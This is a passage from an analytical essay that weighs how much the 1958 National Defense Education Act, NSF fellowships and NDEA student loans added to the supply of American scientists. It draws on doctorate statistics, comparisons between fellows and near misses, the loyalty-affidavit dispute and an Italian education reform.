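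Groen and Rizzo found that men's propensity to earn doctorates rose from 6 percent in 1963 to 10 percent in 1971, then fell to 3.2 percent by 1981. Women were not subject to the draft, and their propensity kept rising for several years after 1971. They conclude that the end of draft deferments probably caused the sudden reversal among men.

Draft avoidance is a weaker explanation for the growth of the 1960s. Women's doctorates rose from 1,128 in 1961 to 3,971 in 1970, or 15 percent a year, against 12 percent a year for men. If avoiding the draft had been the main motive, men's doctorates should have grown faster. The comparison is imperfect because more women were also finishing college, which Groen and Rizzo identify as the main reason for women's growing share of doctorates. Deferments were also available throughout the mid-1950s, when the number of doctorates was flat.

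The draft became a much greater worry once the United States sent large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. Few men who entered graduate school that year to avoid it would have finished before 1970. Deferments could therefore have raised the early-1970s peak, and their end could have steepened the fall, but they do little to explain why growth passed 10 percent in 1962.

### Research money and scientists from abroad

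Growth in research budgets is the most serious alternative to fellowships as an explanation for the rise in the number of scientists. National spending on research and development, public and private, grew by about 8 percent a year after inflation between 1953 and 1969, according to the NSF's historical chapter. University research funding also rose rapidly and supported many graduate students as research assistants. The growth began before Sputnik, but Sputnik also led Congress to provide more money, so only part of the growth was separate from the post-Sputnik programs.

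Immigration is easier to measure. Dove writes that the American space program relied heavily on engineers trained in Europe. The best-known route was Project Paperclip, in which the United States government recruited German and Austrian specialists after the war, partly to keep them away from the Soviet Union. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) reports that 642 specialists arrived under Paperclip and related programs by the end of 1952. Recruitment continued into the early 1960s, and the National Archives hold case files on 1,704 people.

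Paperclip recruits mattered a great deal in certain laboratories. At least fifty worked at the Army's Signal Corps laboratories in New Jersey, where Hans Ziegler, a German engineer, helped bring solar cells to American satellites. But Kaiser puts the number of scientists and engineers with doctorates in the United States at 45,000 in 1950 and 106,000 in 1963. Even if all 1,704 people in the Paperclip files had held doctorates, which they did not, they would have made up less than 3 percent of that increase. Companies also hired Europeans themselves, so Paperclip does not account for all the immigration. None of these immigrants appear in the doctorate series unless they earned a doctorate in America.

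Foreign students explain only a small part of the rise. Thurgood and colleagues put their share of doctorates at 13 percent in 1960–64 and about 15 percent in 1970–74. That works out to about a sixth of the growth between the two periods, with Americans earning nearly all the rest.

### Other countries and an earlier boom

Kaiser's strongest evidence against crediting the 1958 programs with the rise in scientists comes from physics. Between 1890 and 1941, the annual number of American physics doctorates doubled about every thirteen years, more slowly than in chemistry, mathematics or history. Between 1945 and 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field. This boom came before Sputnik.

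Some of that speed comes from a low starting point, since few people had finished doctorates during the war. Doctorates in all fields doubled about every 2.8 years over the same period. Physics still grew far faster than the average, while the GI Bill, the atomic bomb and military research contracts were all drawing people into the field.

Kaiser also looked at whether physics grew in countries that had no NDEA. In Britain, physics doctorates grew at exactly the same rate as doctorates in all fields in the decade after Sputnik. In Canada, the doubling rate for physics doctorates was nearly 20 percent lower than for the rest. In Australia, advanced training in physics roughly followed population growth, even after the country began a nuclear power program in the mid-1950s.

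These comparisons suggest that the satellite alone did not send students into physics, since British teenagers could read about it too. The comparisons are less informative about the American programs, because Kaiser compares physics with other subjects within each country, not total doctorates across countries. American physical sciences also grew more slowly than other fields after 1958, though chemistry may have lowered the overall rate.

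The Soviet Union's growth most resembled America's. The number of physicists starting work there rose by an average of 10.7 percent a year between 1951 and 1974, more than one and a half times the rate for scientists in general. The total number of physicists and mathematicians grew at nearly the same steep rate in both countries for 25 years.

The Soviet Union had no NDEA and no Sputnik scare, but both governments wanted physicists for weapons and were willing to pay for them well before 1957. The similarity fits a long Cold War competition better than the effect of a single American law. It cannot show how much the United States relied on training programs to compete, and these figures count people at work, not people earning doctorates.

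### A spike among astronomers

*Demographics and Growth of the Astronomy and Astrophysics Community* (Knödlseder, 2026) appears to show an effect of the NDEA in one small field. Knödlseder used an online index of astronomy papers to build a database of 297,972 authors who published between 1800 and 2025, and sorted them by the number of years between their first and last papers. He suggests that people who published in only one year were mostly doctoral students.

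There were 197 of these one-year authors in 1960, 391 in 1961 and 195 in 1962. Knödlseder writes that the peak "may reflect the impact" of the NDEA.

The timing does not fit well. The first NDEA fellows started in the autumn of 1959, so a fast student might have published in 1961, but most would have done so in 1962 or later. The effect should also have lasted, because Congress allowed for more new fellowships in the program's later years than in its first, but the number fell straight back.

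The NDEA's first group included only about 280 fellows in all the physical sciences and mathematics, so it could hardly have produced 194 extra astronomers. The counts are worldwide, and the index lists very few authors' institutions from before 1975, so Knödlseder could not check whether the extra authors were American. A large conference volume, or a quirk in how the index recorded names that year, would produce the same kind of spike. If the extra authors were NDEA fellows, they published once in astronomy and then stopped, which would be a poor result for a program meant to produce researchers.

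Knödlseder has better evidence for the effect of the space race as a whole. The number of astronomy authors grew by 0.6 percent a year in the first half of the twentieth century and by 10.2 percent a year between 1945 and 1975. The rapid growth began around 1955, when both superpowers announced plans to launch satellites, and slowed sharply around 1970, after the moon landing. Physics and the earth sciences did not slow similarly at that time.

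People who published their first astronomy paper in 1955 could not have trained in response to an announcement made that year. Many probably moved from neighboring fields for the jobs and money. A government can fill a small field much faster this way than by paying for new doctorates.

### The range of effects that the totals allow

Estimating how many doctorates the programs added requires guessing how many universities would have awarded without them. The table shows four guesses for 1970, all starting from the 8,773 doctorates awarded in 1958. Universities actually awarded 29,498 in 1970.

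| Assumed growth without the programs | Doctorates in 1970 | Extra doctorates to explain |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in 1954–58 | 8,800 | 20,700 |
| 5.6% a year, the average for 1900–58 | 16,900 | 12,600 |
| 7% a year, the NSF's long-run average | 19,800 | 9,700 |
| 9.2% a year, the average for 1920–40 | 25,300 | 4,200 |

The first guess is the least believable because it depends on the numbers staying flat for another twelve years, though college enrollments were already rising and the veterans' departure had probably hidden some growth. The last guess is also doubtful, because it starts from the low numbers just after the First World War, and growth had already slowed to under 5 percent a year in the 1930s.

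The two middle guesses are more reasonable. The 7 percent guess is probably a little high, because the NSF's average includes the 1960s boom itself, and the 5.6 percent guess is probably a little low, because the official count for 1900 included many honorary and bogus degrees. They imply between 9,700 and 12,600 extra doctorates in 1970, or roughly 33 to 43 percent of the total. The propensity calculation, which used a different method, gave a similar figure of about 11,000 for 1971.

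If the extra doctorates were spread across fields in the same proportions as the others, about three in five, or 6,000 to 7,500 that year, were in science and engineering, including psychology and the social sciences. That is a large effect, but it came from everything that changed after 1958, including research grants, the expansion of universities and, by the end, the draft. The NDEA itself could have added a few thousand doctorates a year or close to none, and we can't tell which from the national totals.

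## Graduate fellowships

The Title IV fellowships were the part of the NDEA aimed most directly at producing people with doctorates. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group in Washington, credits them and the NSF's fellowships with having "induced a large number of young Americans" to take up careers in science and engineering. National totals can't confirm or refute that claim, but records of the fellows and of applicants who nearly became fellows provide better evidence.

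### How Title IV and the NSF chose fellows

Title IV of the Act (*Public Law 85-864*, 1958) required a university to apply before its students could. The U.S. Commissioner of Education decided which new or expanded graduate programs qualified and could cap the number of fellowships at each university, which kept a few famous departments from taking them all.

Universities then received fellowships in blocks and picked the fellows themselves, according to the National Academies' *Federal Support of Education*, a chapter from a late-1960s review of the mathematical sciences. Fellows had to study roughly full time and make satisfactory progress. They could take no paid work except part-time teaching or research for the university.

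A Title IV fellow without dependents received $6,600 over three years, and the university could receive up to $7,500 for the same fellow. More than half the money could therefore go toward building up the department, so the program served universities as much as students.

Students could take an NSF fellowship to any university that would admit them. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009) traced the fellowship's history in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, using the agency's records of more than 200,000 applicants. The fellowship began in 1952 at $1,600 a year, plus normal tuition and fees. The NSF typically supported a student for three years, but until 1972 fellows had to reapply every year.

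Expert panels chose NSF fellows in a single national competition, and most winners went to departments that were already strong. More than 90 percent of fellows up to 1993 did their graduate work at universities in the top research category, and five institutions enrolled a third of the fellows in the life sciences. The fellowships could bring good students to good departments, but they did little to create doctoral places where none existed.

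Many of the early NSF fellows were probably already in graduate school when they received the fellowship, so it can't have been why they enrolled. NSF's *Scientific Manpower and Graduate Fellowship Program* (1952) reports 624 awards from about 3,000 applicants. Of these, 569 went to people without a doctorate, only 169 of whom were college seniors about to start graduate school. The money may have helped the other 400 finish.

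Both programs also funded few women, although Eisenhower's officials had named women as an obvious source of additional scientists. Women received about 5 percent of NSF awards in the 1950s. In the NSF program's first decade, 12 percent of women who applied won, compared with 17 percent of all applicants. Title IV required full-time study, which shut out many women with children. By the late 1960s, the mathematicians writing for the National Academies thought that women might be dropping out between college and the doctorate at six times the rate of men. They proposed 100 part-time fellowships for women. Such fellowships were more likely to produce additional PhDs than fellowships for men already two years into a doctorate.

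### Testing the 70 percent estimate

Kaiser estimated a 70 percent rise in funding capacity by dividing 1,750 new fellowships a year by the 2,500 existing doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. The doctorate figure is about right, since Thurgood and colleagues counted an average of nearly 2,400 a year in those fields for 1955–59. The fellowship figure is too high, and most of the fellowships went to other fields.

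Kaiser counted 7,000 fellowships in four years, but the original law allowed only 5,500, with no more than 1,500 in any year. He may have used a five-year total, since a fifth year at 1,500 would bring the total to exactly 7,000, an average of 1,400 a year. Congress amended the clause on the number of fellowships in October 1961, when the original program had less than a year left (U.S. Code, 2018).

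The first-year figure of 28 percent in physical science and mathematics may leave out engineers, but Kaiser's figure of 2,500 includes them. The last row of the table therefore makes a generous allowance for engineers.

| Assumption | Fellowships a year in these fields | As a share of 2,500 doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser: 7,000 in four years, all in these fields | 1,750 | 70% |
| 5,500 in four years, all in these fields | 1,375 | 55% |
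| 5,500 in four years, 28 percent in these fields | 385 | 15% |
| 5,500 in four years, 40 percent in these fields | 550 | 22% |

The Act therefore added something like 15 to 22 percent, if the first year's mix of fields was typical of the next three. If 70 percent of the fellows finished, which is about the rate for NSF fellows in later decades, the fellowships in the third row would have produced about 270 doctorates a year, or 11 percent of the existing number.

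Kaiser's method leaves out the fact that Title IV fellows could keep their awards for three years, which counts in the Act's favor. By the autumn of 1961, three classes, or up to 4,000 people, could have been studying at once. If the same share as in the first year were in physical science and mathematics, that would be about 1,100 people. In fiscal 1959 the NSF offered 866 one-year graduate fellowships in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics, according to its *Fellowship Awards Offered* (1959). Within three years, Title IV may have been supporting more students in these fields than the NSF had been when Title IV began, even though most Title IV fellows were studying other subjects.

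But fellowships of every kind paid for only a small part of graduate study. The National Academies chapter gives figures for the roughly 9,400 full-time graduate students in the mathematical sciences in 1965–66.

| Main source of support | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistantships | 3,625 | 38% |
| Own money | 2,782 | 30% |
| Federal fellowships, including NDEA and NSF | 1,203 | 13% |
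| Research assistantships on federal grants | about 750 | 8% |
| Federal traineeships | 632 | 7% |
| Private fellowships | 366 | 4% |

Federal fellowship programs together supported about one in eight students in a field that officials particularly wanted to expand, so it seems unlikely that one of those programs could have raised the total capacity to fund students by 70 percent.

The table also suggests that, without fellowships, most of the mathematics students who held them would probably have taught undergraduates or paid their own way, as two-thirds of their classmates did. Some would not have enrolled, and the fellowships increased the number entering graduate study only by drawing in these students.

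### What became of the Title IV fellows

Congress renewed the Title IV fellowships several times, and the last authorization ended in June 1973, according to the U.S. Code. The program lasted fifteen years, although the alarm that led to it faded within two years.

The official review came four years later, in *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977), which the National Research Council wrote for the U.S. Office of Education. It covered whether fellows earned a doctorate, how long after college that took, what they planned to do when they finished, how many joined a university faculty, and how many went on to supervise dissertations.

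These measures suit a program that favored future college teachers. Supervising dissertations is the most demanding of the five, since a professor who trains ten new PhDs has given back several times what the public spent on training one.

None of the five measures can show what the fellowships added without a good comparison group. Many new PhDs in the 1960s became professors whether or not they had held a fellowship. Comparing fellows with people who just missed a fellowship would be especially difficult for Title IV, because each university picked its own fellows and there was no national list of near misses.

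A Title IV class of 1,500 fellows, 70 percent of whom finished, would produce 1,050 doctorates. The annual number of American doctorates in all fields rose by about 11,900 between the late 1950s and the late 1960s. Classes of that size could account for roughly 9 percent of the rise at most, if none of the fellows would have finished without the money. If half of the 1,050 would have finished anyway, the share falls to between 4 and 5 percent. Congress changed the number of fellowships again in 1963, 1964 and 1968, so these percentages apply to the program at its original scale.

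### Winners and near misses

The NSF's national competition provides better evidence because the agency kept records of the people it turned down. Its expert panels sort applicants into quality groups. According to *Review of National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship* (Belanich, DeMaio and colleagues, 2019), Quality Group 1 is the top 5 percent of applicants, all of whom receive offers. Quality Group 2 is the next 10 percent, about half of whom receive fellowships, and the rest receive an honorable mention.

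Of the available comparisons, the one between winners and losers within Group 2 comes closest to a fair test. A National Academies panel made this comparison for the applicants of 1979–81. In its report (National Research Council, 1995), the panel treated the difference in completion rates as a sign of how much the program added to the supply of new doctorates. The National Research Council's earlier *Early Career Achievements of National Science Foundation Graduate Fellows of 1967-1976* (1988) covered the group closest to the Sputnik years and, according to a later NSF review of these studies, used the same kind of comparison.

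In 2002 Goldsmith, Presley and Cooley of the research organization WestEd evaluated the program again for the NSF. Their concluding chapter, *Key Findings and Implications for Policy and Practice*, reports that 73 percent of the fellows of 1984–88 earned doctorates within eleven years, up from 68 percent of the fellows of 1979–83. Those who finished took about five and a half years on average. Group 1 fellows finished most often, followed by Group 2 fellows and then Group 2 applicants without a fellowship, the same order found in studies of earlier classes. Fellows also finished sooner than the Group 2 applicants without a fellowship.

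Fellows did better than near misses in every period that anyone checked, but some of the difference must come from selection rather than the money. Group 1 and Group 2 fellows both had the money, yet Group 1 fellows finished more often, which suggests that the panels could tell to some extent who would finish. The NSF also used applicants' ranks to choose the winners within Group 2, so those winners were probably a little stronger than the losers to begin with.

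That bias is probably modest. The NSF also considered geography, field and demographic background when choosing among Group 2 applicants, so some were turned down for reasons that had little to do with their ability. The fellowship probably does help people finish, but by less than the raw difference suggests.

The largest study of this kind is *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (2014), for which Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues surveyed fellows and honorable mentions from 1994 to 2011. They gave more weight to the honorable mentions who most resembled fellows on paper. The main result, as Belanich and colleagues summarize it, is that fellows were more likely to complete a doctorate within ten years. This weighting corrects for recorded differences, such as test scores, but not for differences that only a panelist reading the application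 would notice.

The evidence is weaker for other outcomes. Goldsmith and colleagues compared fellows with other students in the same doctoral programs and found no significant difference in early career productivity. They also found no evidence that holding an individual award, rather than some other kind of support, improved fellows' career options. NORC (2015), the University of Chicago research organization that ran the 2014 evaluation, reported that more fellows than honorable mentions worked in higher education. This may be because panels looking for promising researchers prefer people who want to be professors.

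The differences were small partly because the applicants who were turned down had other options. NSF applicants mostly attended leading departments, where other students also had fellowships, traineeships or research assistantships. Universities had decided whom to admit before the NSF announced its winners, so the award had almost no effect on admissions. For most recipients, the fellowship replaced another source of money.

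Goldsmith and colleagues did find a clear benefit in departments that relied on teaching assistantships, where fellows taught less and could take more courses or explore more research. Belanich and colleagues cite a 1992 study by the economists Ehrenberg and Mavros, which found that students on fellowships or research funding finished more often, and sooner, than students who taught or paid for themselves.

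Title IV may therefore have done more per fellow than the NSF's program, even though it was less directed toward science. It sent students to new and growing departments, which had fewer research grants and less money of their own. Students there without a fellowship were more likely to support themselves by teaching, or to leave. This is a guess based on later evidence about different students, but it contradicts the usual assumption that the most selective fellowship does the most good.

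### A defense fellowship limited to certain fields

The Defense Department's fellowship, which began in 1989, is closer to what people often imagine the NDEA was. It pays full tuition and a stipend for up to three years, but only in fields the department has chosen, such as materials science, oceanography and computer science. Belanich and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, searched public records on a random sample of 360 people who won it between 2000 and 2009.

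At least 83 percent of the program's fellows earned a doctorate within ten years. Nationally, the ten-year rate was 55 percent in mathematics and the physical sciences and 64 percent in engineering. This comparison overstates the program's effect, because the department accepts only about one applicant in ten and its fellows would probably have beaten the national average anyway. NSF fellows, who are also chosen competitively, finished at about the same rate as the department's fellows.

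The program seems to have been directed. Of the fellows whose jobs the researchers could trace, 95 percent worked in their own fields. About a quarter had worked for the Defense Department or on its contracts and grants, and another 37 percent had worked in some way for other parts of the government. In computer science and the biosciences, about half worked for companies on projects that did not directly serve the government.

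The review was partly a reply to Senator John McCain, who had complained in 2016 that the department spent $352 million on 3,200 fellows who owed it nothing in return. That is about $110,000 each. His complaint would also have applied to the NDEA, whose fellows owed no service either. Restricting the fields at the start was enough to keep nearly everyone in science, but not to keep them in defense work.

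### What a higher stipend buys

To get more from a fellowship program, a government can offer more awards or raise the stipend. Freeman and colleagues estimated the effects of both and found that a 10 percent higher stipend brings 8 to 10 percent more applicants.

They reached this result by dividing applicants into nine fields and comparing, for each field and year, the number of applicants per science and engineering graduate with the ratio of the stipend to young college graduates' earnings. The raw history is consistent with this result. The NSF raised the stipend from $3,900 in 1979 to $14,000 in 1991, and the applicant rate rose sharply. Between 1991 and 1999 the stipend rose by only $1,000 while young graduates' earnings rose by about $7,600, and the rate fell. Then the stipend doubled from $15,000 to $30,000, and the number of applicants rose from 4,852 in 1998 to 8,939 in 2004.

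The last of these changes gives a quick check on the estimate. If applicants grow in proportion to the stipend raised to some power *e*, then

8,939 ÷ 4,852 = 2^*e*

which gives an *e* of about 0.88, in the middle of the range that Freeman and colleagues report. (A value of 1 would mean that doubling the stipend doubles the applicants.)

This may be a little high for two reasons. College graduates were having more trouble finding jobs after 2001, and Freeman and colleagues show that applications have tended to rise in weak job markets since the late 1980s. They also assume that the NSF changed the stipend for reasons unrelated to the supply of applicants, but in 1999 an outside committee recommended a higher stipend partly because applications had been falling. If applications were going to recover anyway, the estimate wrongly attributes some of the recovery to the raise.

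Suppose a program has 9,000 applicants and gives 1,000 of them $30,000 a year. Raising the stipend by 10 percent costs $3 million a year and attracts another 720 to 900 applicants. The program still supports only 1,000 people, so each new applicant either is rejected or displaces someone else. The same $3 million could instead fund 100 more fellows at the old rate.

The higher stipend improves the group of winners because the panel can choose from a larger pool. Freeman and colleagues found that raises attracted some very able applicants and increased the winners' average skill, as measured by test scores, grades and references. The 100 extra awards would go to people the panel had previously rejected, which should lower the average, but the drop turned out to be modest. That makes sense, because in the NSF's 2002 figures about 40 percent of Group 2 received no offer, though the panels had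 judged everyone in that group good enough for a fellowship. A program can grow a good deal before it runs out of qualified applicants.

If the aim is to add scientists, more awards look like the better use of the money, at least at the NSF's scale. But neither estimate shows how many people became scientists as a result. Applying takes some time and a few letters of reference, and many applicants will go to graduate school whether or not they win. An 8 percent rise in applicants could mean that 8 percent more people want to be scientists, or only that more people think it is worth applying.

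A high stipend can also cause trouble within departments. When the NSF fellowship stipend reached $27,500, universities complained about the pay gap between fellows and everyone else in the same laboratory, and in 2003 the next outside committee asked the NSF to study the side effects.

### The NSF fellowship since the 1960s

The NSF gave about 1,000 fellowships a year in the 1960s, with a peak of 1,373 in 1966. The number fell to around 500 in the 1970s and 1980s and had recovered to between 900 and 1,000 by the early 2000s, but the number of science graduates kept growing. The agency gave 5.4 fellowships per thousand bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 1952–56 and 2.2 in 2000–04. Most of that drop came suddenly, around 1970.

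The mix of fields also changed. Physical science, mathematics and engineering received 71 percent of the awards in 1952–56. By 2004 the physical sciences' share had fallen from 49 to 15 percent, while engineering's had risen from 13 to 30 percent. The NSF aims to accept a similar proportion of applicants in every field, so the awards mostly follow what students want to study. A fellowship of this kind will not by itself bring more people into a particular subject.

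NSF offered 2,500 fellowships for the 2026–27 academic year and had nearly 14,000 applicants (NSF 2026). Each fellowship provides three years of support that the student can use over five years. About 18 percent of applicants won, compared with an average of 13.5 percent between 1952 and 2004. The agency reports that more than 40 of its 70,000 fellows since 1952 have won Nobel Prizes, though much of that may be a selection effect.

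The 2,500 awards happen to match the number the NSF and Title IV together offered in a typical year of the early 1960s, when colleges granted less than a third as many science and engineering degrees as in the early 2000s.

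## Student loans and wider access to college

The loans in Title II of the NDEA went mainly to undergraduates, and to far more people than the graduate fellowships did. They could also add scientists at an earlier stage than fellowships could, by leading poor but able eighteen-year-olds to go to college instead of taking a job.

### How the money reached students

The government gave colleges money to lend to their students. It divided the money among the states by their number of full-time college students, and the colleges in each state applied for a share. Each college collected the repayments and put them back into its loan fund for later students. The college had to contribute one-tenth of the fund itself, but could borrow that amount from the government if it could not afford it.

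Students could borrow without security, and only minors might need a co-signer. Someone who left college owing $2,000 would repay about $230 a year for ten years. The aid director at American University told Congress that his loan committee looked for "academic promise and need" (quoted in Rose 2016, *The Public Policy Roots of Women's Increasing College Degree Attainment*).

Congress divided the loan money among the states by college enrollment, which favored states where many young people already went to college. That was an odd choice for a program meant to bring in people who were missing out. For school equipment, Congress instead gave poorer states more money per child.

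Colleges had very little to lend in the first year. Harvard asked for $250,000, the most the law allowed any college in a year, and got $26,807, according to Comstock's *University Gets $26,807 Federal Gift For Loans*. Massachusetts colleges together got about a tenth of the $2.3 million they requested. The University of Kansas asked for $100,000 for spring 1959 and expected $40,000 at most, according to the University Daily Kansan's *The National Defense Student Loan Program* (1959).

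The table gives the federal ceilings in the 1958 Act and in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-665* (1964), which extended the program. The last column is an estimate of how many loans each ceiling could have paid for, assuming that colleges added the minimum and that the average loan was $550, as it was at Kansas in the mid-1960s.

| Fiscal year | Federal ceiling | Loans this could fund |
|---|---|---|
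| 1959 | $47.5 million | 96,000 |
| 1960 | $75 million | 152,000 |
| 1961 | $82.5 million | 167,000 |
| 1962 | $90 million | 182,000 |
| 1965 | $163.3 million | 330,000 |
| 1966 | $179.3 million | 362,000 |
| 1967 | $190 million | 384,000 |
| 1968 | $195 million | 394,000 |

The actual numbers were probably lower, especially in fiscal 1959, when funding fell well short of the ceiling and much of it arrived partway through the academic year.

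Repayments were supposed to keep the funds going, but many borrowers did not repay on time. After the program became the National Direct Student Loan program in 1972, Congress's auditors examined 19 schools. According to GAO's *Status Of Office Of Education's National Direct Student Loan Funds*, at least 18 percent of loans were delinquent at 14 of those schools, and the auditors did not expect most funds to support themselves soon.

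### Half a million "fellowships"

Kaiser credits the Act with half a million undergraduate "fellowships" in addition to its graduate fellowships. The undergraduate awards must have been loans, since the final Act gave undergraduates no scholarships.

Kaiser's figure of half a million is believable as a number of loans. The funding ceilings for the first four years would have covered about 596,000 loans, so the figure fits if Congress provided most of the money. But each loan was for one year, and many students must have borrowed more than once. If the typical borrower took two loans, the full ceilings would have helped about 300,000 people.

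Calling the loans fellowships also makes them sound much more generous than they were. Suppose a student borrowed $550 two years before leaving college and would otherwise have paid 6 percent interest from the start. The repayments under the Act would be worth about $400 at the time of borrowing, so the subsidy was about $150. A Title IV fellow received $2,000 in the first year alone and repaid nothing.

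### The preference for scientists

Loan preference went to students with strong records in science, mathematics, engineering or languages, but a borrower who was good at high school algebra could still major in history. Harvard's financial aid director told The Harvard Crimson that students with such records probably made up most of those entering the college, so the preference could have done little to steer borrowers there toward particular fields.

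The loan program rewarded only one career, schoolteaching, and it canceled as much debt for English teachers as for physics teachers. A physics graduate who went on to a doctorate could put off repayment without interest, but still owed the full amount.

National figures show no sign of a shift toward science either. Its share of bachelor's degrees hardly changed in the 1960s, while the loan program grew several times over. Other factors could have offset the loans' effect, but the loan terms gave students little incentive to choose science.

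### Women, income and race

The loans reached women, whom the fellowships had mostly missed. Rose cites a survey in which women were 49 percent of the college freshmen who had student loans in 1960, when men still earned most bachelor's degrees. GI Bill benefits had gone overwhelmingly to men because they required military service.

Rose, a political scientist at Duke University, argues that the NDEA and the Higher Education Act of 1965 helped women eventually overtake men in earning bachelor's degrees. She builds a case study of each law from congressional hearings and debates, memoirs, oral histories and government surveys of borrowers. Women's organizations did little to push for the NDEA, and its sponsors did not present it as a measure for women. Opponents fought over race, religion and federal control, and Rose thinks this helped women because hardly anyone organized to keep them out.

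This explains well how women came to be included, but it doesn't measure how many of them would have missed college without a loan. Rose notes that women's degrees were already rising steadily in the 1950s, so the loans may have contributed to the rise but could not have started it. Debt cancellation for teachers probably appealed more to women than to men, since teaching was one of the main careers open to women, but those who became schoolteachers did not add to the supply of researchers.

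A better test was possible at the University of Kansas. In one year in the mid-1960s, it received nearly 1,800 aid applications and made awards to just over 1,300 students, turning many others down because the money ran out. Someone could have compared how many students in each group stayed in college. The comparison would still have made the loans look somewhat more effective than they were if the aid office had picked the most promising applicants, as American University's committee tried to do.

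Kansas students needed about $1,500 a year, so the average loan covered a little over a third of the cost. That could determine whether a student who was a few hundred dollars short went to college. At the hearings on the 1965 law, an association of school counselors submitted statements from high school students. One of them, a steelworker's son called Mike, had learned about government loans in tenth grade and said they gave him "a feeling that the money will be there and I'll have a chance". The counselors wanted the bill to pass and presumably chose students whose statements would help. Still, Mike was planning for college two or three years ahead because he knew he could borrow. If a loan program increased enrollment, it would do so by encouraging this kind of planning.

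The Act did much less about race. Lister Hill and Carl Elliott, its main sponsors, had both signed the 1956 "Southern Manifesto" against the Supreme Court's school desegregation ruling. According to Rose, they kept the bill vague enough to offer aid without discrimination while leaving Southern colleges segregated. Black students could borrow to attend colleges that admitted them, but the Act did not make other colleges do so. Black women may have gained more than Black men, since Rose notes that Black families were more likely to pay for a daughter's education than a son's. A degree could get a daughter a teaching job, when her main alternative was domestic service.

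### The loyalty affidavit

Maher (2016) reports in *Divided by Loyalty* that 32 colleges refused to join the loan program or withdrew from it between 1958 and 1962 because they objected to the loyalty condition Senator Karl Mundt had added to the bill.

Borrowers had to swear allegiance to the United States, a requirement few colleges fought for long. They also had to sign an affidavit that they did not believe in overthrowing the government by force or illegal means, and did not belong to or support any organization that did. The National Science Foundation had required similar affidavits since 1950, so the idea was not new to scientists. But the loans extended the requirement to far more students, and college presidents feared it would become the model for all later federal aid.

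Bryn Mawr and Haverford refused to take part from the start. Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, at first took the money while calling the loyalty provision "odious", according to The Harvard Crimson's *NDEA Loyalty Provisions Brought Fruitless Battle For Educators Since 1958* (1961). He changed his mind after a repeal bill by Senators John F. Kennedy and Joseph Clark failed in the summer of 1959. That November, Harvard rejected $357,873 and Yale also withdrew.

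In a letter that appears in The Harvard Crimson's *Corporation Vote Rejects NDEA Student Loan Funds* (1959), Pusey objected that the affidavit singled out students, and the neediest of them, for distrust. He also argued that it would catch nobody, since a real subversive would sign it. Yale's president, A. Whitney Griswold, compared the affidavit to the religious tests that churches and states had once used to control universities. Brandeis's faculty dean pointed out that farmers and businesses got federal money without proving their loyalty.

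Senator Strom Thurmond answered that nobody had to take a loan. That is a reasonable reply to students who can pay for college another way, but for those who can't, refusing to sign may mean not going.

Most college presidents disliked the affidavit but accepted the money. Vassar's president, Sarah Blanding, called the requirements "offensive" in January 1960 but kept offering the loans, according to Vassar College's *January 13, 1960* (1960). Two months later 600 students petitioned the trustees to withdraw from the program, and the college did so that June.

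Sources disagree about how many colleges withdrew. Vassar College's *March 18, 1960* (1960), an entry in the college's chronology, says that 153 did so before the repeal. Maher's figure of 32 is more likely to be right. He used lists kept by the American Association of University Professors, and he counts another 166 colleges that protested but stayed in. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center likewise describes more than 150 institutions as objecting, so the chronology probably counted colleges that only protested as having withdrawn.

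President Eisenhower agreed with the critics, saying at a press conference in late 1959 that the oath of allegiance should be enough, Time reported. The Senate voted in June 1960 to drop the affidavit, but the House never took up the bill. President Kennedy signed the repeal on 16 October 1962. The repeal also ended the affidavits for NSF fellowships and research stipends, according to Physics Today's *Loyalty Affidavit* (1962).

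The dispute probably reduced the program's lending very little. Thirty-two colleges were less than 3 percent of the 1,201 that had loan funds in the first year. Other colleges were asking for more money than they could get, and the law let the government move unused funds between states, so money that Harvard turned down could go to their students. Needy students at Harvard and Vassar lost access to the loans, as did students elsewhere who would not sign. Harvard could expand its own loans, but most colleges were not as rich.

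The colleges that had protested quickly returned to the loan program. Harvard took $240,000 in the fall of 1962 and asked for $1 million by 1964, according to The Harvard Crimson. Swarthmore was one of the last major colleges to return, after the repeal.

### What happened when Italy opened its science degrees

A study of a reform in Italy compares similar students with and without access to college more cleanly than any American study of the loans does. Until 1960, only graduates of academic high schools could take a university degree in science or engineering in Italy. A 1961 law also admitted graduates of industrial schools, who had practical training in technical subjects, at first through an exam for a limited number of places and from 1965 without limits.

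Bianchi and Giorcelli (2017), in *Scientific Education and Innovation*, traced 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973. They matched the school records to university transcripts, social security files and patents, and found 869 inventors. They then compared how industrial and academic graduates changed after the reform. Anything else in the Italian economy that pushed everyone toward science or patents should have shown up in both groups.

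The reform clearly brought people into science. Among those who left school between 1965 and 1968, the share of industrial graduates who earned a science or engineering degree rose by 17.2 percentage points relative to academic graduates. That overstates the net gain, because academic students began to avoid those degrees, perhaps in favor of subjects still closed to industrial graduates. But the share of high school graduates across Italy who became new science students also rose, from 11.1 percent in 1960 to 18.6 percent in 1965.

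The effect on invention was stranger. The table shows how the chance of ever holding a patent changed for industrial graduates with science degrees, compared with similar people before the reform and with academic graduates who took the same kind of degree.

| Left high school | Top quarter of school grades | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–64 | −0.4 points | +6.6 points |
| 1965–68 | −6.8 points | +7.9 points |
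| 1969–73 | −6.3 points | +5.3 points |

For the top quarter, the later falls in patenting were more than half of the old rate. The degree had given these people alternatives to technical factory jobs, which produced many patents. Some became self-employed engineers or took public jobs, which they could not have done with only a high school diploma. Only 0.6 percent of self-employed engineers ever patented anything, compared with 1.6 percent of employees in private firms. Graduates with lower grades mostly stayed in manufacturing and rose to better positions, where they were more involved in developing new products.

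Patents are a crude measure, and the lost ones may not have mattered much. When Bianchi and Giorcelli counted only people with American patents, which cost Italians more to obtain, the decline among the most able disappeared but the gain among the others remained.

Bianchi is cautious about applying this to the United States. He told Government Executive's *STEM Degrees Are Good for Careers* (2017) that Americans with only a high school education produce few inventions, so giving them a degree could hardly make them invent less. He does expect that in the United States, too, many employers want people with scientific training, including employers who do no research. He gives the example of physics students who go to work on Wall Street.

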